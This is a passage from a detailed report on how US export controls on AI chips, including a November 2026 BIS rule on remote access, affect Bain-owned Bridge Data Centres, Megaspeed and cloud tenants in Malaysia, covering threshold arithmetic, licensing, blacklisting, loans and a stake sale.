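- 68,400 kW ÷ 130 kW = about 526 racks
- 526 racks × 72 chips = about 38,000 chips

This is the maximum for one type of hardware, not a count of what was there. Storage and network equipment also need power, and operators rarely fill a hall to its limit. "Earmarked" capacity may include space that Megaspeed reserved but never occupied. But older Nvidia servers use less power per chip, so a hall could hold more of them.

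The same arithmetic helps explain why Bloomberg doubted that Megaspeed's data centres could hold its imports. At 130 kW per rack, 136,000 chips would need about 246 MW, three and a half times what Megaspeed had at its largest site. The real requirement was lower because many of the chips were older models. Megaspeed also had other sites, including some in Indonesia, and chips in storage use no power. The gap was a good reason to inspect the company, but it wasn't enough to establish where the chips were.

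### A chip's location and its user

Smuggling chips is illegal. The policy dispute is about remote access in cases like Aolani's, where the chips stay in Malaysia and the main user is Chinese, but the owner supposedly is not.

Nvidia argues that the rules permit this "by design", and that selling to foreign clouds brings money and jobs to the United States. The argument is also about security, because a rented chip belongs to a known company at a known address. Nvidia can count it, the cloud firm can close a customer's account, and the US government can block further deliveries to the owner. None of this is possible once a chip is in a data centre in Shanghai. If Chinese companies cannot rent American chips, they will also spend more on Chinese ones and help Huawei to improve them.

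Critics, including security officials and politicians in Washington, call remote access a loophole. The controls were meant to slow Chinese AI by limiting the computing power available for training, but a developer can train a model equally well on rented chips. The developer can then copy the finished model's files to China in hours and keep them even if its account is later closed.

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to use it to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres, the Wall Street Journal reported. The location of the chips may matter little if engineers can bring the data in and take the model home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports, according to Fortune (2025).

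If the aim is to slow Chinese AI, as Tom's Hardware describes it, the critics are right that renting 36,000 of Nvidia's best chips to ByteDance works against it, even though the hardware stays out of Chinese hands. Nvidia's better argument is that Chinese companies unable to rent its chips would turn to Huawei's. Those chips still trailed Nvidia's in software and support, so a ban on renting would probably have hurt Chinese developers for some years. It is much harder to judge whether a ban would also have strengthened Huawei enough to cancel that benefit.

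### What a landlord, an inspector and a cloud firm can check

Bridge knows which company signed the lease, and it can record what enters and leaves the building and measure how much electricity the servers use. It could have noticed if many of Megaspeed's racks had gone idle or been removed. It cannot tell from a meter whether the person logged in is in Singapore or Shanghai, because the hall's power use would be much the same. A lease could require a tenant to disclose its own customers, but Bridge has not published its lease terms.

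An inspector can check the machines' serial numbers against the seller's records and see whether the machines are running, but the findings hold only for the day of the visit. Nvidia's statement that it had accounted for Megaspeed's chips is useful evidence of where they were in 2025, but it does not show who was using them or where they went after February 2026. Nvidia also had a conflict of interest, because Megaspeed was its best customer in the region. US officials do not have that conflict, but they need the host country's cooperation to visit a site.

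The cloud firm knows the most about the users. It has their contracts and payments, and it can see how many chips each account occupies and for how long. But it may not know what a customer is training or whether the customer is reselling the time. In Megaspeed's case, the authorities doubted the cloud firm itself, so its customer list was not enough to resolve their doubts. They needed to know who had paid for US$4.6 billion of hardware, and they could not learn that from a chip count or a share register naming Tan Yong Pong.

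Bridge named Zenlayer, a new cloud firm, for the 68.4 MW in a letter to its banks. Zenlayer also sells computing to others, and its customers there remain unknown.

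## The US rule on remote access and Bridge's position, September to December 2026

Until November 2026, a cloud firm with no Chinese owner could install American AI chips in Malaysia and rent them to a company in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had held since 2009 that its rules did not cover computing power sold over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November largely ended this. BIS can still change the rule after the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

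### Two licence requirements

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added two licence requirements, one that depends on where chips go and another on who uses them.

The country requirement covers Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips will end up somewhere else. Anyone sending advanced AI chips to these countries, or transferring them within one, now needs an export licence. Chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction.

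The end-use requirement applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to a "significant" amount of computing power. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The rule also covers other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide applications case by case.

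The requirement covers both direct and indirect access, so it still applies if a cloud firm sells its computing time to a second firm that resells it in Shanghai. Avoiding questions does little to help, because "knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers.

The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses videos for users of a social network or products for visitors to an online shop. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security.

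India is not one of the five countries. The table shows how the two requirements would combine at Bridge's sites in Johor and Navi Mumbai, on a plain reading of the rule and assuming that each Chinese user gets enough computing power to count as significant.

| Chips go to | Main user | Country licence | End-use licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud firm in Johor | American company | No, but the supplier reports | No |
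| American cloud firm in Johor | Chinese company | No, but the supplier reports | Yes |
| Japanese firm in Johor | Japanese company | Yes | No |
| Japanese firm in Johor | Chinese company | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese firm in Johor | Chinese company, for recommendations only | Yes | No |
| Japanese firm in Navi Mumbai | Chinese company | No | Yes |

### How many chips reach the threshold

Computing power becomes significant above 12 million TPP in total. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the newer B200 at about 2,250 trillion, which gives:

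- H100: 989 × 16 = about 15,800 TPP, so 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips
- B200: 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 TPP, so 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = about 330 chips

The threshold is equivalent to about 330 B200s, which is very little for a large data centre. They fit in five racks and draw roughly 0.6 MW, less than 1% of the 68.4 MW that Bridge reassigned from Megaspeed to Zenlayer. The 36,000 B200s that Aolani planned to install for ByteDance come to about 1.3 billion TPP, 108 times the threshold.

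A cluster of 760 H100s is still enough to train an advanced model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, reported in 2024 that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100 in computing power. The cluster would supply that many chip-hours in about five months.

Splitting chips between buildings may not keep a cloud firm below the threshold. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance their workloads over a network, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A firm that ran halls at Sedenak and Ulu Tiram as one system would probably have to count their chips together.

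It is less clear whether a supplier's Chinese customers count together or separately. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes the threshold as covering computing supplied to Chinese "companies", while Wiley's summary refers to "an entity". A cloud firm that rents ten B200s to each of 40 small Chinese businesses would be over the limit if they count together, but far below it if they count separately. Morrison Foerster advises companies to raise this question in their comments to BIS.

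### Chips already installed

The rule also covers chips that were in place before November, but less strictly. A data centre that was already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS does not order anyone to remove the chips or switch them off, but a data centre that carries on without a licence will "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious only for owners that will need more American chips, such as a cloud firm that wants to expand or replace its hardware.

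A data centre that starts serving large Chinese users after the rule took effect needs a licence, even if the chips arrived years earlier for another purpose. The requirement also applies to later owners who had no part in the original purchase.

Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable". Companies had reason to think renting out chips was allowed, because BIS had confirmed its 2009 position in 2014. If BIS now treats some of those rentals as violations, cloud firms could be held liable for deals they made in good faith.

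### The case for the rule

BIS presents the end-use requirement as a logical extension of existing controls. Chinese companies already needed a licence to receive these chips, and in May 2026 BIS confirmed that their subsidiaries abroad did too, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). BIS argues that models trained on rented chips could support cyber-espionage, disinformation and weapons development just as well as models trained on chips a company owns.

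The rule is more consistent on this point than what it replaced, because it treats renting much like buying. Its ownership checks also address doubts about who was behind Megaspeed.

The recommender exception will be hard to police because ByteDance both runs TikTok's recommendations and develops large AI models, and the same chips can do both jobs. A supplier would have to rely on ByteDance's account of what it runs on them, or on a cloud firm's records.

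The government's motives were mixed. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) This is unusual. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

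The Commerce Department was under pressure at the time over reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive and has since returned. The rule came out the day President Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping. According to *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Trump often announces measures against Chinese technology before such meetings. There is therefore some chance that he will soften the rule as part of a deal.

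### Objections in Malaysia and the industry

Malaysia has a lot to lose, since data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2%, or RM123.5 billion, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, said investors had not left Johor but had become "more selective". He expected fundraising to be difficult for projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply with US rules.

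An unnamed person in Shanghai who used to manage a data centre project in Malaysia was gloomier, telling Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The former manager argued that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity before they had customers for it, and may have intended half of it for Chinese clients.

The estimate is best treated as an upper limit because it assumes that nearly all Chinese demand disappears, although recommender systems are exempt and BIS may grant some licences. Industry sources also pointed out that Malaysia hosts many ordinary cloud services for social media and online shopping.

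Some of the capacity would probably not have been built anyway. The same person said that operators sign for more power than they may need because the possible profit outweighs the penalty for not using it. In November, Malaysia's investment minister put the maximum demand of the country's 117 data centres at about 23,500 MW, dozens of times what was running in Johor in mid-2025.

A better objection to the country requirement is that it burdens businesses with no connection to China. A Malaysian bank now needs a licence to buy chips for its own use in Johor, while an American competitor there does not. BIS justifies this by citing the risk of smuggling, but the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage in five growing markets.

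### The blacklisting of Megaspeed

On 24 November the US government added Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List. The three listed under Malaysia were MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Speedmatrix. According to Mustaffa, the US government saw a "significant risk" that these three would help advanced chips reach buyers or uses it had not approved.

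In response, Malaysia's trade ministry had the country's investment agency, MIDA, tell data centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. This instruction goes further than the Entity List, which does not in itself stop a landlord from renting a data hall to a listed company. DayOne then moved to end its contract with Speedmatrix.

Malaysia had good reason to act quickly, because in the new rule BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower standing in the US export control system. The ministry said Malaysia would not let itself be used to get round export controls, and promised to act against anyone who had broken the law.

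Bridge had replaced Megaspeed by February, so the notice should have required little of Bridge. The country requirement may matter more for the servers Megaspeed kept there. If they are still in Malaysia and a new owner wants to take them over, the transfer may now need a US licence.

Further restrictions may follow. US lawmakers want to add several export control measures to the annual defence bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026). Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls on 3 December (*Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, The Washington Sun, 2026).

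### What the rule asks of Bridge

Bridge leases out buildings and owns no AI chips, so most of the new duties fall on its tenants and their suppliers. It is less clear who is responsible when services change after the chips arrive. BIS puts that duty on the owner, the "operator of the overseas data center" or whoever makes the transfer. The operator could be Bridge, which runs the building, or the tenant, which provides the computing. The tenant is the more natural reading, though a cautious landlord would want BIS to confirm it.

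Nearly all of Bridge's capacity is in Malaysia and Thailand, and it plans to invest in Singapore. All three are among the five countries. Its only operating market outside them is India, where it is small. At its main sites, Bridge can now serve American tenants much more easily than other tenants. Bain's ownership does not change this, because the exemption depends on which company receives the chips.

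Zenlayer is a Los Angeles company, so it would appear to qualify for the exemption. The end-use requirement would still apply if it supplied Chinese customers above the threshold, which it could do with a tiny part of its 68.4 MW.

How the US controls affect ByteDance at MY06 depends on what it runs there. Chips for a ByteDance company already needed a licence before November, but older or less powerful servers that deliver TikTok videos may not be subject to the controls. The rule would hurt Bridge most if Bridge had counted on cloud firms renting new halls to serve ByteDance or other Chinese AI developers, as Aolani planned to do somewhere in Malaysia.

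### The loans

Bridge borrowed US$2.8 billion for its Malaysian operations in 2025 and spent much of 2026 trying to increase the loan. By October it was in talks with banks to raise the total to about US$6.6 billion, and the deal could have gone to market as early as November. This comes from unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *Bain's Bridge Data Centres seeks to upsize loan to US$6.6 billion* (2026). Bridge declined to comment.

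Citi and JPMorgan added terms on US chip exports to a loan for Bridge, according to *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. The news came two days after the government released the rule. The exact wording is not public. If the terms make Bridge answerable for its tenants' compliance, they could matter more to the company than the rule, because a lender can normally demand repayment when a borrower breaks the terms of a loan, even if the government takes no action. Bridge would then have a strong reason to ask tenants who their own customers are.

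A separate loan of up to US$6 billion for a data centre in Thailand had stalled by October, The Business Times reported, citing the same unnamed people. The loan ran into trouble around the time Thailand suspended construction of 49 data centres in September over their energy use. The US rule came out two months later, so it cannot have been the cause. Banks were also growing wary of the sector and approaching their limits on lending to it.

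The US$6 billion Thai loan is puzzlingly large. Bridge announced its Chonburi campus as a US$1.2 billion project of up to 200 MW, or US$6 million per megawatt. At that price, the loan would pay for about 1,000 MW. Bridge must have had in mind a much larger project, or something more expensive than buildings, such as servers. It is also unclear whether the Chonburi campus is among the 49 suspended sites.

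### The sale of a stake

Bain was looking for a partner and had put at least 40% of Bridge up for sale earlier in 2026, aiming for a valuation of US$5 billion. By mid-November the leading bidder was La Caisse, a Canadian pension fund, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters report published by The Straits Times as *Canada’s La Caisse in talks for stake* (2026). One source said Bain might sell up to half of its holding and could sign within weeks, but the talks were not exclusive.

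A third person said that some bidders valued Bridge at only US$4 billion. A 40% stake would be worth US$1.6 billion at that valuation, compared with US$2 billion at Bain's target. The lower offers may predate the US rule, which came out two days before the report, and investors were already worried about how much AI companies were borrowing, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to the rule. But the rule gives a buyer another reason to bargain, particularly if Chinese demand was part of Bridge's growth plan.

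Bridge seems to know that its customer list matters to buyers. One of the people told Reuters that the company wanted a broader range of customers and had signed new contracts with "global tech companies", but did not name them or say how much capacity the contracts covered. If these customers are American, they could bring chips into Malaysia without a country licence, and Bridge would be less exposed than its history with ByteDance and Megaspeed suggests. By early December neither Bain nor La Caisse had announced a deal.
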